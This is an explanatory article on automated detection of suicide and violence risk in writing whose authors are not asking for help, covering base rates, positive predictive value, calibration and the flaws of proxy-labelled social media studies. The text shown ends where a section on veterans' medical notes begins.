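# Detecting suicide and violence risk in writing that does not ask for help, and the base-rate problem

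## Why rare risk in ordinary writing is hard to flag correctly

Suicide and violence risk detection means trying to identify, from what people write or say, who may be about to kill themselves or harm someone else. Clinicians, teachers, relatives and friends have long done this work, and software now does some of it. Programs scan social media posts, school accounts, medical notes and chatbot conversations, and flag passages that look worrying. A flag may lead to a referral, which means passing the case to someone outside the system, such as a parent, a clinician or the police. Much of the writing these programs scan is unsolicited text, meaning that its author is not asking the reader for help. Suicide and serious violence are also so rare that most flags are wrong, even when the software is good.

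Take an invented diary entry:

> Gave my sister the good headphones. Answered every message I owed. Tired in a way sleep doesn't fix, but calm today. I won't need this notebook after Sunday.

The entry could be a farewell, or a note from somebody who is moving abroad on Sunday after two weeks of packing. It states no intention, so any risk it carries is implicit risk, which a reader can only infer from tone, metaphor, context or a change since earlier entries. Rereading the four sentences will not settle the question, but a plane ticket would, and last month's entries might. It would also help to know how often people who write like this are in danger. Readers forget this frequency more easily than any other evidence.

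People who text a crisis line have already said that something is wrong and expect an answer, so a volunteer who misreads a message can ask what it meant. Because they chose to seek help, they are also much more likely to be at risk than people writing in a diary, so a worried guess about one of them is more likely to be right.

Waiting for people to ask for help is not enough, because roughly 50 to 60% of those affected do not tell others about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), a review of the evidence on predicting suicide. Suicide prevention already tries to address this by training gatekeepers. *Key Components and Barriers in Web-Based Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training*, a 2026 review, defines gatekeepers as people outside the mental health professions, such as teachers, parents and peers, who learn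 to recognise warning signs, start a conversation about suicide and connect the person to professional help. Within six months, one Dutch online course drew 8,040 people with a formal role, such as health workers and school staff, and 1,142 informal helpers, such as relatives and friends, according to *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (2026).

Software that scans ordinary writing takes over the gatekeeper's tasks of noticing possible risk and passing it on, but often leaves out the conversation in between. A teacher who worries about an essay can talk to the pupil and get more evidence before anyone phones a parent. Software also covers far more people. A teacher with thirty pupils who worries needlessly about one in twenty will have one or two unnecessary conversations. A program with the same error rate and a million writers will produce about fifty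 thousand unnecessary alerts.

### What a flag can be about

A flag on the diary entry could refer to what the text says (these sentences read as a goodbye), the author's present state (this person is suicidal tonight), or the author's future act (this person will attempt suicide). It helps to keep these three targets of detection separate.

Claims about the text, the author's present state and a future act have to be checked differently. A second reader can judge what the text says. Somebody has to ask the author about their present state, and the author may not answer truthfully. Testing a claim about a future act requires waiting to see what happens, and any help given in the meantime can change the outcome. If a friend visits a flagged diarist on Saturday and the diarist is alive on Monday, nobody can say whether the flag was false or the visit prevented a suicide.

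A flag can correctly identify despair in a text and still be wrong about the author, since song lyrics, fiction and gallows humour can express despair the author doesn't feel. Even when the author does have suicidal thoughts, the flag can be wrong about whether they will act on them. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide, and treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide. Among people outside psychiatric care, 22% of those who died by suicide had expressed such thoughts when assessed, against 4% of those who did not. Yet only 0.3% of the people in these non-psychiatric groups who expressed suicidal thoughts went on to die by suicide. The studies differed so much that the pooled figures are rough, but no plausible correction would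 raise 0.3% enough to predict that a particular person will die by suicide. A flag on everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts would have been correct as a record of what they said, but wrong about 997 times in 1,000 if its recipient took it to mean "this person will die by suicide".

Conversely, 78% of the people in those groups who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the assessment. Some were surely hiding them. Others may not have had them yet, because suicidal thoughts rise and fall quickly. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which 11 to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

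Clinicians have long made a similar distinction between a person's current state and what that person will later do. *The Prediction of Suicide* (1984) argues that profiles meant to predict who will die by suicide must produce too many false positives because suicide is rare, but that clinicians can still recognise people at increased risk.

### How common the targets are

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of people or texts in a population that have the condition sought. For suicide, it depends heavily on what is being detected. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use services, estimated rates for 2025 from the self-reports of more than 60,000 people. Among adults, 5.3% (13.9 million) had serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% (2.3 million) made an attempt. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 10.3% had serious thoughts, 5.1% made a plan and 2.9% made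 an attempt.

Deaths are far rarer. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,789 suicides in the provisional data for 2025, almost the same as the 48,824 in 2024. *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, gives an age-adjusted rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people for 2024, or about 0.014%. In 2025, for each person who died by suicide, about 60 people aged 12 or over reported an attempt and about 340 reported serious thoughts of suicide.

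All of these are yearly rates for people. Most software scans single texts, and a person who had suicidal thoughts in March may have written about other things for the rest of the year, so the base rate is likely to be lower among texts than among their authors. A shorter time span also lowers it. Teismann and colleagues show this with a model of patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the groups at highest risk. They assume a test that identifies 56% of the patients who will die by suicide and correctly rules out 79% of the rest. The test gives about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over one year, about 660 over one week and about 4,600 over one day. The diary entry mentions Sunday, and a prediction about that day is much harder than one about the coming year.

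### From a good detector to a wrong flag

Sensitivity is the share of cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

Someone who receives a flag, such as a school counsellor, needs to know how likely it is to be correct, and neither number measures that. The positive predictive value (PPV), which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flags that are correct. A false flag is one placed on a text or person without the condition it is meant to indicate.

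The PPV follows from the other two numbers and the base rate. Write C for "is a case" and F for "gets a flag". The probability of being a case, given a flag, is by definition

P(C given F) = P(C and F) / P(F)

The top of the fraction is the chance of being a case multiplied by the chance that a case gets a flag, which is base rate × sensitivity. The bottom has to cover both ways of getting a flag. One is to be a case that the detector catches, again base rate × sensitivity. The other is to be a non-case that the detector wrongly picks out, (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). So

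PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a program scans the writing of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are at risk, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 people at risk. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which makes 49,950 false flags. Of the 50,850 flags, 900 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, is 1.8%.

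Detecting more of the people at risk would hardly help. Even 100% sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 2.0%. Specificity matters far more because it applies to the much larger group of people who are not at risk. Raising it to 99% would cut the false flags to 9,990 and bring the PPV to 8.3%, but eleven in twelve flags would still be false. For half the flags to be correct at 90% sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.9%.

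The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly. It is how many times as often a flag occurs among real cases as among non-cases, or sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). In the example, it is 90% divided by 5%, which is 18. Multiplying the odds before the flag by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 18 to 999, so the person is still very probably not at risk. The same calculation shows how much the human gatekeeper's conversation could change the probability. If the answer to a direct question had a likelihood ratio of 10, independently of the flag, it would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 15%.

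In the next table, the imaginary detector's sensitivity stays at 90% and only what it is meant to detect changes. The base rates come from SAMHSA and KFF, except for the 0.1% from the worked example.

| Target | Base rate | PPV at 95% specificity | PPV at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide in a year, adults | 5.3% | 50% | 83% |
| Suicide attempt in a year, adults | 0.9% | 14% | 45% |
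| Worked example | 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Death by suicide in a year | 0.014% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Half of the detector's flags are correct in the top row, compared with about one in 400 in the bottom row. These figures assume the detector is equally accurate at both tasks, but foreseeing a death is harder than recognising suicidal thoughts, so a real detector would do worse in the bottom row than the table shows.

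Real data show the same pattern. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (2024) tested a depression questionnaire for teenagers. Answering "nearly every day" to its ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, had a specificity of 99.6% for suicide attempts but a PPV of 4.8%. The item also missed many cases, as 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had reported no such thoughts on it.

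Repeatedly scanning one person's writing raises the chance of a false flag. If a detector with 99% specificity per entry scans 100 diary entries by someone who is not at risk, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. Errors about one writer are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a specificity that seems excellent for a single text can still be too low for scanning a year of entries.

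A yes-or-no flag hides all of this from the person who receives it, whereas a calibrated probability would show it. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the people given a 5% risk turn out to be cases. Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk. A program that gave every American a 0.014% risk of suicide this year would be well calibrated overall but useless for identifying who was at greater risk, while one that ranked people very well could still state risks ten times too high. In the worked example, a calibrated system would attach an average probability of 1.8% to its flags, which gives a different impression from "high risk". Researchers dispute whether a PPV that low makes prediction useless, and the answer depends partly on the consequences of each false flag.

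### Why accuracy and the area under the curve hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of people whom a detector classifies correctly, is the most familiar way to score a detector, but it is nearly useless for rare events. For example, in *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, a study of 7,560 US hospital patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 patients (0.7%) later showed suicidal behaviour. The study gives the model's true and false flags at five thresholds. In the table below, PPV and accuracy are calculated from the counts, and the last row adds an imaginary model that never flags anybody.

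| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Cases missed | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 47 | 3,914 | 5 | 1.2% | 48.2% |
| 80% | 33 | 1,502 | 19 | 2.1% | 79.9% |
| 90% | 19 | 751 | 33 | 2.5% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 12 | 375 | 40 | 3.1% | 94.5% |
| 99% | 1 | 75 | 51 | 1.3% | 98.3% |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 52 | none | 99.3% |

The model's accuracy rises steadily as it identifies fewer of the people at risk, and is highest when it identifies none of them. At every threshold, at most about 3% of its flags are correct.

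In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen described how the rarity of suicide limits its prediction, and noted that the same limits apply to any other infrequent behaviour or event, which includes violence. Planned attacks on schools or workplaces are much rarer than suicides, so a detector for threatening essays has the same limits with a lower base rate.

A year later, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) extended the argument to psychological tests in general. By its standard, a test is efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rates alone. In the table above, someone using only the base rates would flag nobody and be correct for 7,508 of 7,560 patients. Flags improve on that total only if more of them are true than false, so the PPV has to exceed 50%.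 This standard counts a missed suicide and a needless alert as equally bad, which hardly anyone would accept, but it does show how little high accuracy proves. Meehl and Rosen added that they could not evaluate most published tests, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) recounts that they also noticed their fellow psychologists tended to treat the probability of a sign among people with a condition as if it were the probability of the condition among people with the sign. In the worked example, those two probabilities are 90% and 1.8%. Someone who has read that many suicidal people give away their possessions could easily make the same mistake when reading about the headphones.

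Modern studies tend to emphasize the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It is a fair measure of ranking, but it does not reflect the base rate, because it always compares one case with one non-case, as if the two were equally common. The multiple sclerosis model had a respectable AUC of 0.77 and the PPVs shown in the table.

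Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The models had AUCs from 0.69 to 0.93 and likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then estimated the positive predictive value (PPV) of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations. For repeat self-harm among people leaving hospital after self-harm, where the yearly base rate is 16%, the PPV would be 66%. For suicide in the general population, where they put the yearly rate at 0.01%, it would be 0.1%.

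Study design can hide the problem even from readers who check the PPV. Many studies gather equal numbers of cases and non-cases, which sets the base rate at 50%. If the detector from the worked example were tested on 500 people at risk and 500 others, it would produce 450 true flags and 25 false ones, for a PPV of 95%. The same detector had a PPV of 1.8% at the lower base rate used earlier. In one of the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, which concerned children in emergency departments, cases made up 47% of the sample and the PPV was 90%. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 1.5%, the review's figure for self-harm in the general population, the PPV would be about 14%.

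### Tenfold risk and the "double whammy"

Reports of risk factors mislead in a related way, because they usually give relative risks. Teismann and colleagues take an example from a study of more than 80,000 people who filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. One item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm during the past two weeks. People who had such thoughts nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who answered "not at all". About 1 in 3,000 of those who answered "not at all" died by suicide, or 0.03%. Among those with near-daily thoughts, the rate was about 10 in 3,000, or 0.3%, so 99.7% did not die by suicide. Their answer is good evidence about their state at the time, and they may well have been in great distress and in need of care, but it is weak evidence that they would die by suicide.

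In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) worked out how strong a predictor of a rare outcome would have to be and found that rarity causes problems both when researchers build a prediction tool and when someone uses it.

Building a risk-prediction tool requires data with enough cases of the outcome. Suppose that 1% of people without some risk factor have the outcome, and that the factor doubles the risk. A study would need over 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect if half the population has the factor, and over 14,000 if one person in ten has it. These figures are for a single factor. For models with more, a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcome events for each factor considered. Fanshawe and Fazel mention a machine-learning study that had 2,978 factors and 222 events, when the rule would require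 nearly 30,000. A model with so few events and so many factors can easily fit chance patterns in its data and then fail on new people.

More data would fix that, at least in principle. It would not fix the other blow. To move a person from a 1% risk to a 10% risk, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11. Reaching 25% takes 33, and reaching 50% takes 99. The pooled estimates of Spittal and colleagues stop just short of 10. In terms of relative risk, Fanshawe and Fazel derive the formula

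relative risk = (PPV − base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)]

For a tool to have a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% at a base rate of 1%, the people it flags would have to be about 246 times as likely to have the outcome as everyone else. The tenfold risk from the questionnaire is far below that. Software that scans the public would face a base rate well under 1%. At the general US suicide rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 800 to indicate a 10% risk.

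Fanshawe and Fazel do not dismiss such tools. An increase in estimated risk from 1% to between 5 and 10% can still inform a clinician who has other evidence, and it may prompt a safety plan, which takes few resources. They also consider predicting a more common outcome, such as self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A much larger share of flags would then be correct, as the top row of the first table shows. But most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so reliably detecting those thoughts does not establish whether the writer will act on them.

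## Reddit and Twitter posts: detecting suicidal thoughts that are not stated

Most research on implicit risk uses public posts, which are plentiful and easy to collect. To train or test a detector on them, researchers need to know which authors were suicidal. They almost never do, so they use a proxy label, an observable substitute such as membership of a forum or a reader's opinion. A detector trained this way learns to identify posts that match the proxy, whether or not their authors had suicidal thoughts.

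### Who counts as a case

The easiest way to label a post as suicidal or non-suicidal is by the forum it appears in. Reddit has a forum called r/SuicideWatch where people write about their own suicidal thoughts. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, used 231,998 posts, half from r/SuicideWatch, all labeled suicidal, and half from r/teenagers, all labeled non-suicidal. These labels would be wrong for a worried brother asking for advice on r/SuicideWatch, or for a teenager in danger posting on r/teenagers. The two forums also differ so much in subject and tone that a program could separate them fairly well without learning anything about suicide.

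Another approach is to have people read the posts. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (Zuromski, Low and colleagues, 2024) used posts from RallyPoint, a social network for the US military. The researchers used keywords to find likely posts among 5.3 million, and human readers labelled about 8,000, counting a post as suicidal only if it explicitly mentioned the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. On a test set with about ten non-suicidal posts for each suicidal one, the best model had a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 96% and a PPV of 64%. The researchers reread 16 of its false positives. All 16 described risk factors such as depression or used words related to suicide, but none explicitly described the writer's own suicidal thoughts. The model was therefore wrong about the text of these posts, but some of the writers may still have been suicidal,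 and the labels can't show whether they were.

In *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues (2020) labelled Twitter users as cases if they ever tweeted about having suicidal thoughts, and the model scored tweets from at least a day earlier. Its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 78.9% at the threshold that best balanced the two. The study does attempt early detection, but it counts anyone who has suicidal thoughts and never tweets about them as a control. At least half of suicidal people tell nobody, so the controls could include many of the people a detector of implicit risk should find.

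Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, measured how much damage proxy labels do, though for schizophrenia and not for suicide. They trained one model on each of three proxies:

- 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account, all of whom counted as having the illness
- 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis
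- 153 people whose tweeted diagnosis clinicians had judged to be genuine, from a starting sample of 635

All three models did well on held-out data with the same kind of label, but badly on social media data from patients with a clinical diagnosis. The model trained on followers did worst, which makes sense, because carers, clinicians and charities follow such accounts too. Clinical appraisal of the tweets helped, but the model trained on the appraised tweets still did significantly worse than one trained on patients' own data. The usual test on a held-out part of the dataset could not have revealed the problem, because that part has the same faulty labels.

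### Five hundred cases and five hundred controls

Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, tried to detect suicidal thoughts that Reddit users had not yet stated. From an archive of posts for April 2019, they took 500 users who had posted on r/SuicideWatch and 500 controls who had never taken part in a mental-health forum. They used a model to predict which users would go on to post on r/SuicideWatch. For users who did, they gave the model only material from before the person's first post there, including about ten of the person's own posts on average. For each control, they gave it the first ten posts.

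"Early" here means a day or two, because a user's last ordinary post came on average 1.5 days before their first post on r/SuicideWatch. The archive covers a single month, so someone whose first post there appears to be from April may have already posted there in March.

The term "implicit" has better support. Two psychologists on the team read the histories of 150 cases and found no explicit suicidal content before the r/SuicideWatch post in 87% of them. The other 13% contained only vague or indirect distress. They also found that 84% of the first r/SuicideWatch posts explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis. That is decent for a proxy, but if the sample was typical, about 80 of the 500 cases (16%) are labelled on little more than the person having posted in that forum.

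The researchers added a new input, which they call the user's information environment. They mapped who had commented on whose posts, up to three steps away from each user, and ranked the people in this network by how well connected they were. For each of the user's posts, they then took ten posts by the ten top-ranked neighbours, choosing those closest in time. They gave different mixtures of this material to DeBERTa, a language model they had trained further for the task. The scores below include F1, a common summary of PPV and sensitivity that is high only when both are high: 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

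| What the model read | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own posts | 84% | 85% | 0.84 |
| Own posts and comments | 80% | 78% | 0.78 |
| Own posts and comments, plus others' replies | 76% | 77% | 0.76 |
| Top neighbours' posts only | 92% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Own posts and top neighbours' posts | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Everything | 75% | 56% | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, adding neighbours' posts improved performance by an average of 10% over the baselines. The gain was smaller over the strongest baseline, which used the user's own posts, with F1 rising from 0.84 to 0.90. When the researchers added posts by random strangers instead of neighbours, F1 fell to 0.68, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. Shuffling the posts also lowered the best model's F1, to 0.73, which suggests that change over time carries some of the signal.

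The fourth row is surprising because the model did almost as well without using any text by the person it was classifying. Neighbours of the cases wrote more about mental health and life struggles than the cases did (24% of their content against 16%), and anxiety words made up twice as large a share of their writing. Shimgekar and colleagues take this as a sign that suicidal thinking is partly social, and note that neighbours of controls show no such pattern.

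That comparison is weaker than it looks because the controls have never taken part in a mental-health forum. They therefore have fewer contacts there, and only the cases can have earlier posts from a forum about depression. The model may have partly learned to recognise people who spend time in mental-health forums. Testing this would require controls who say in such forums that they are depressed but are not suicidal. A school or platform that used the detector would encounter many such people.

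### Correcting a score for the real base rate

Half of the people in that study were cases. As the previous section showed for flags, a balanced test set makes the PPV look far better than it would be in ordinary use. Balanced training data similarly inflates a classifier's scores. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that the writer is suicidal only if half of all writers are suicidal. Readers who naturally take the score as a probability will therefore overestimate the risk in ordinary use.

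The correction takes one line. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1. On a balanced set, the odds before anyone reads the text are 1 to 1, so all of the 9 comes from the text: it is the likelihood ratio. If the real base rate is 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, and 9 / (9 + 99) is 8.3%. The general rule, which also covers test sets that are not balanced, is

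corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds before the text / test-set odds before the text)

The next table applies it to scores from a balanced set. The 5.3% column uses the yearly rate of serious suicidal thoughts among US adults.

| Score on a balanced set | At a 5.3% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 50% | 9.0% |
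| 0.999 | 98% | 91% | 50% |

The corrected probability is 50% when the score equals one minus the base rate. If the base rate is 1%, a writer who scores below 0.99 is probably not a case.

The same arithmetic applies to the PPV of a whole test. The best model of Shimgekar and colleagues had a PPV of 90% on a balanced set, which falls to 8.3% at a base rate of 1%. The real rate on Reddit may be lower. Of the 18.3 million posts in the April 2019 archive, 10,037 were on r/SuicideWatch, or about one in 1,800. If the same share of users posted there, about one flag in 200 would be correct.

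The correction assumes that the score was calibrated on the balanced set. If only 80% of the posts that scored 0.9 in that set were suicidal, the corrected figure at a prevalence of 1% is 3.9% rather than 8.3%.

It also assumes that the non-cases in the test resemble the non-cases in the world. Zuromski and colleagues picked posts for labelling partly by keywords, so their non-suicidal posts probably included an unusual number about depression or other people's suicides. Most ordinary posts are easier to classify, so specificity might improve in real use. The Reddit controls are unusually easy to classify, so specificity would probably fall. The size of that fall can't be calculated, because the people missing from the control group were never tested for false flags.

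### Asking the author

Some researchers have asked people directly about suicidal symptoms. In an early example, *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (2016), Braithwaite and colleagues recruited 135 US Twitter users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them a four-item questionnaire. Seventeen scored above the clinical cutoff. A program counted how often each person's latest tweets used words from categories such as achievement, religion and anger, and the researchers fitted a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of cutoffs on those counts.

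The tree found 9 of the 17 and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 118, for a sensitivity of 53%, a specificity of 97% and a PPV of 75%. According to the abstract, algorithms can "easily" tell people at high risk from the rest, and the accuracy was 92%, but a program that flagged nobody would have been 87% accurate. The PPV also depends on the base rate, which was 13% in this sample. At a base rate of 1%, the PPV would be about 15%. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three false flags. If the tree had wrongly flagged six people, it would be about 10%.

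Four years later, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) ran a similar but larger study, *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*. Their 1,002 Facebook users, also from Mechanical Turk, completed a standard suicide-risk questionnaire and shared up to a year of posts, 83,292 in all. The questionnaire classified 36% of them as at "general risk", which includes a passive wish to be dead, and 13% as at "high risk", which requires a method, an intention or a plan. Both rates are unusually high, as is common among Mechanical Turk workers.

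A neural network that predicted suicide risk directly from posts did poorly, with an AUC of 0.62 for general risk (guessing gives 0.5). A second network was also trained to predict each person's personality traits, loneliness, worry, depression and anxiety, and it used these predictions to estimate suicide risk. Both networks were given only the posts during testing, but the second had an AUC of 0.75 for general risk and 0.70 for high risk.

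Ophir and colleagues then checked whether the network was identifying only people who wrote about suicide. They searched the posts of 33 at-risk users it had correctly identified for forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die". Only one of the 72 uses was in a message directly about suicide. A typical example of the others was "my back is killing me". Swear words and words for distress, pain and illness best distinguished these users, while words about family, gratitude and religion distinguished the users whom the network had correctly classified as not at risk. The decision tree from 2016 also treated frequent religious words as a sign that a person was not suicidal.

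Ordinary posts contain a signal of suicide risk even when they don't mention suicide, but it looks more like general unhappiness than anything specific to suicide. The signal is also fairly weak. At an AUC of 0.75, the network ranks an at-risk user below one who is not at risk one time in four. The forum studies report much better scores, but the Facebook result is probably more trustworthy because its labels come from people's own answers and its comparison group still includes unhappy users who are not suicidal.

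### A test made only of implicit texts

Real examples of unstated suicidal thoughts are hard to collect, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, had a language model write them. For each text in their dataset, DeepSuiMind, they picked a pattern of thinking that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as taking one failure as proof of endless defeat, and a source of stress, such as a factory closure. They replaced direct thoughts of death with something oblique, like staring at a blank screen, and told the model to base the text on these elements. Two annotators read each text, and the researchers kept the 1,308 that both thought contained suicidal ideation.

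Song and colleagues report an F1 of 99.7% on a 1,605-text version of this dataset. In the first stage of their system, BERT, a small language model that needs little compute, classifies the short posts on which it has high confidence, about two thirds of the total. The rest go to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, a large language model classifies each text three times, under instructions to be ultra-sensitive, conservative or balanced. The system takes the majority label and uses BERT to break ties. In the other, a large language model answers set questions about the text (suicidal intent, level of distress, a plan, metaphor, hints of farewell), and simpler statistical models combine the answers with BERT's score.

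All 1,605 texts are suicidal, so the F1 of 99.7% doesn't measure whether the system can tell suicidal texts from others. False flags are impossible, which makes the PPV 100% whatever the system does. F1 therefore depends only on sensitivity, and a program that flagged every text would score 100%.

In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 with the ultra-sensitive instructions came close to being that program. Its F1 was 99.5% on DeepSuiMind but 71% on the Reddit posts, which implies that it flagged about 82% of the posts from r/teenagers. With the balanced instructions, it flagged only 52% of the DeepSuiMind texts. It may have missed about half of them, or it may have been right that many are merely sad. Nobody can find out, because the texts have no author to ask, so the labels can at most describe what is written.

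The two-stage system did far better than GPT-5 on Reddit. The version with the form had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of about 98%, estimated from its F1 score. At a base rate of 1%, its PPV would be roughly 32%. That would be impressive if it held for other people's writing, but r/teenagers is not a representative sample.

Li and colleagues concluded the opposite about the same kind of text, that language models struggle badly with implicit suicidal thoughts. However, they measured whether the models replied suitably. They gave the texts to eight models as if a user had written them, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. A reply counted as suitable only if it avoided making the person feel worse, went beyond general reassurance, did not encourage dependence on AI and pointed to outside support. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5.

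A model can detect despair and still fail this test because its reply doesn't suggest talking to someone. This may have happened often, judging by the paper's second experiment. The researchers told the models in advance that the person had been expressing existential concerns and to respond carefully. This should have helped if the main problem was failing to detect despair. But the share of suitable replies rose for two models and fell for six, although replies with very low grades became rarer for seven of the eight. Newer models have since replaced those in both papers, so the scores are weak evidence of current ability, but the test's faults would remain with any model.

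### What a detector has learned to notice

Training data can also cause a detector to miss some kinds of problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained ALBERT, a small language model, on Reddit posts labelled for suicide risk. They then examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured the distance between the average feature activity for posts about a given problem and the average for unrelated Reddit posts. A distance of 0 means that the two groups of posts activate the same features in the same proportions.

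Posts about unemployment stood out, with a distance of 0.90. Posts about hopelessness and financial crisis were at about 0.2. Those about racism, bullying and immigration were between 0.015 and 0.024, so the model represented a post about being bullied almost the same way as a post about nothing in particular. When Ghanadian and colleagues trained the model on both real posts and posts ChatGPT had written to cover the neglected topics, bullying rose to 0.21 and immigration to 0.20.

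The posts used to measure these distances were machine-written too, so the second model may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the distances for unemployment and hopelessness did not rise. The distances also do not show how the model's flags would change. But they suggest that a detector could do well on average and still regularly miss people whose despair has an unusual cause.

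### Probabilities stated by language models

A large language model can be asked, without task-specific training data, how likely it is that a writer is suicidal. An answer of 5% would be more useful than a flag, but only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Neither of the language-model tests above measured calibration, because Song and colleagues told the models to answer with a label, and Li and colleagues graded the models' replies.

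A model's stated probability may be unreliable. GPT-5 flagged 52% of a set of texts under one set of instructions and 99% under another, and a stated probability could swing in the same way. The prompt also has to say where the text comes from, because the correct probability depends on how many of the writers there are suicidal. Suppose the diary entry about the headphones has a likelihood ratio of 9. If 20% of the writers are suicidal, as might be the case in a clinic, the probability that this one is suicidal is 69%. If 1% are, it is 8.3%. A model given only the entry's four sentences has to assume a base rate, and whoever reads its answer will not know which one it assumed.

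Checking calibration for a rare outcome also requires many people. Among 1,000 writers with a true risk of 1%, we would expect about 10 cases, but chance alone could easily produce 5 or 16.

### What a fair test set would need

A better test would sample people from the population in which the detector will be used, rather than sampling forum posts. Researchers would collect what these people write anyway and ask them about suicidal thoughts at around the time of writing. People who have such thoughts but never post about them would then count as cases. If the detector is meant to predict attempts, researchers would also have to follow participants over time.

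The non-cases should include people who are grieving or depressed, who quote bleak lyrics, who joke that an exam will kill them or who write about a friend's suicide, in their natural proportions. The sample also needs a great many non-cases, because among 1,000 of them a detector with a specificity of 99% produces about ten false flags and one with 99.9% produces about one. A sample the size of the 2016 Twitter study is too small to distinguish the two detectors.

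Such a test would be expensive because, at a base rate of 1%, finding 100 cases takes 10,000 people. Ophir and colleagues started with 2,685 participants but could use only 1,002. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 27,000 people to get 10,000 they could use. They could reduce the work by collecting writing from all the cases and a random sample of the rest, then weighting that sample back up to its real share, but everyone would still have to answer the questionnaire.

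The test should also use writing from a later period than the training data. As an extra check, Roy and colleagues trained their model on tweets from before August 2018 and tested it on tweets from the following months. The AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.88 in their main test.

Machine-written texts could still help test whether a detector responds to context. A researcher could pair the headphones entry with two different histories, one with a plane ticket in the previous day's entry and one with a month of worsening despair, and see whether the detector's score changes. But estimating how often its flags are wrong would require real entries.

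## Veterans' medical notes: predicting suicide and testing the predictions

Researchers who study Reddit or Twitter posts can rarely find out what happened to the people who wrote them, but researchers who use health system records often can. Doctors and nurses write notes to record symptoms, explain a prescription or brief a colleague. These notes are unsolicited text, although they are usually written about the person at risk, not by them. Death certificates are also on file, so researchers can check a prediction against whether the patient later died by suicide instead of relying on a proxy label.

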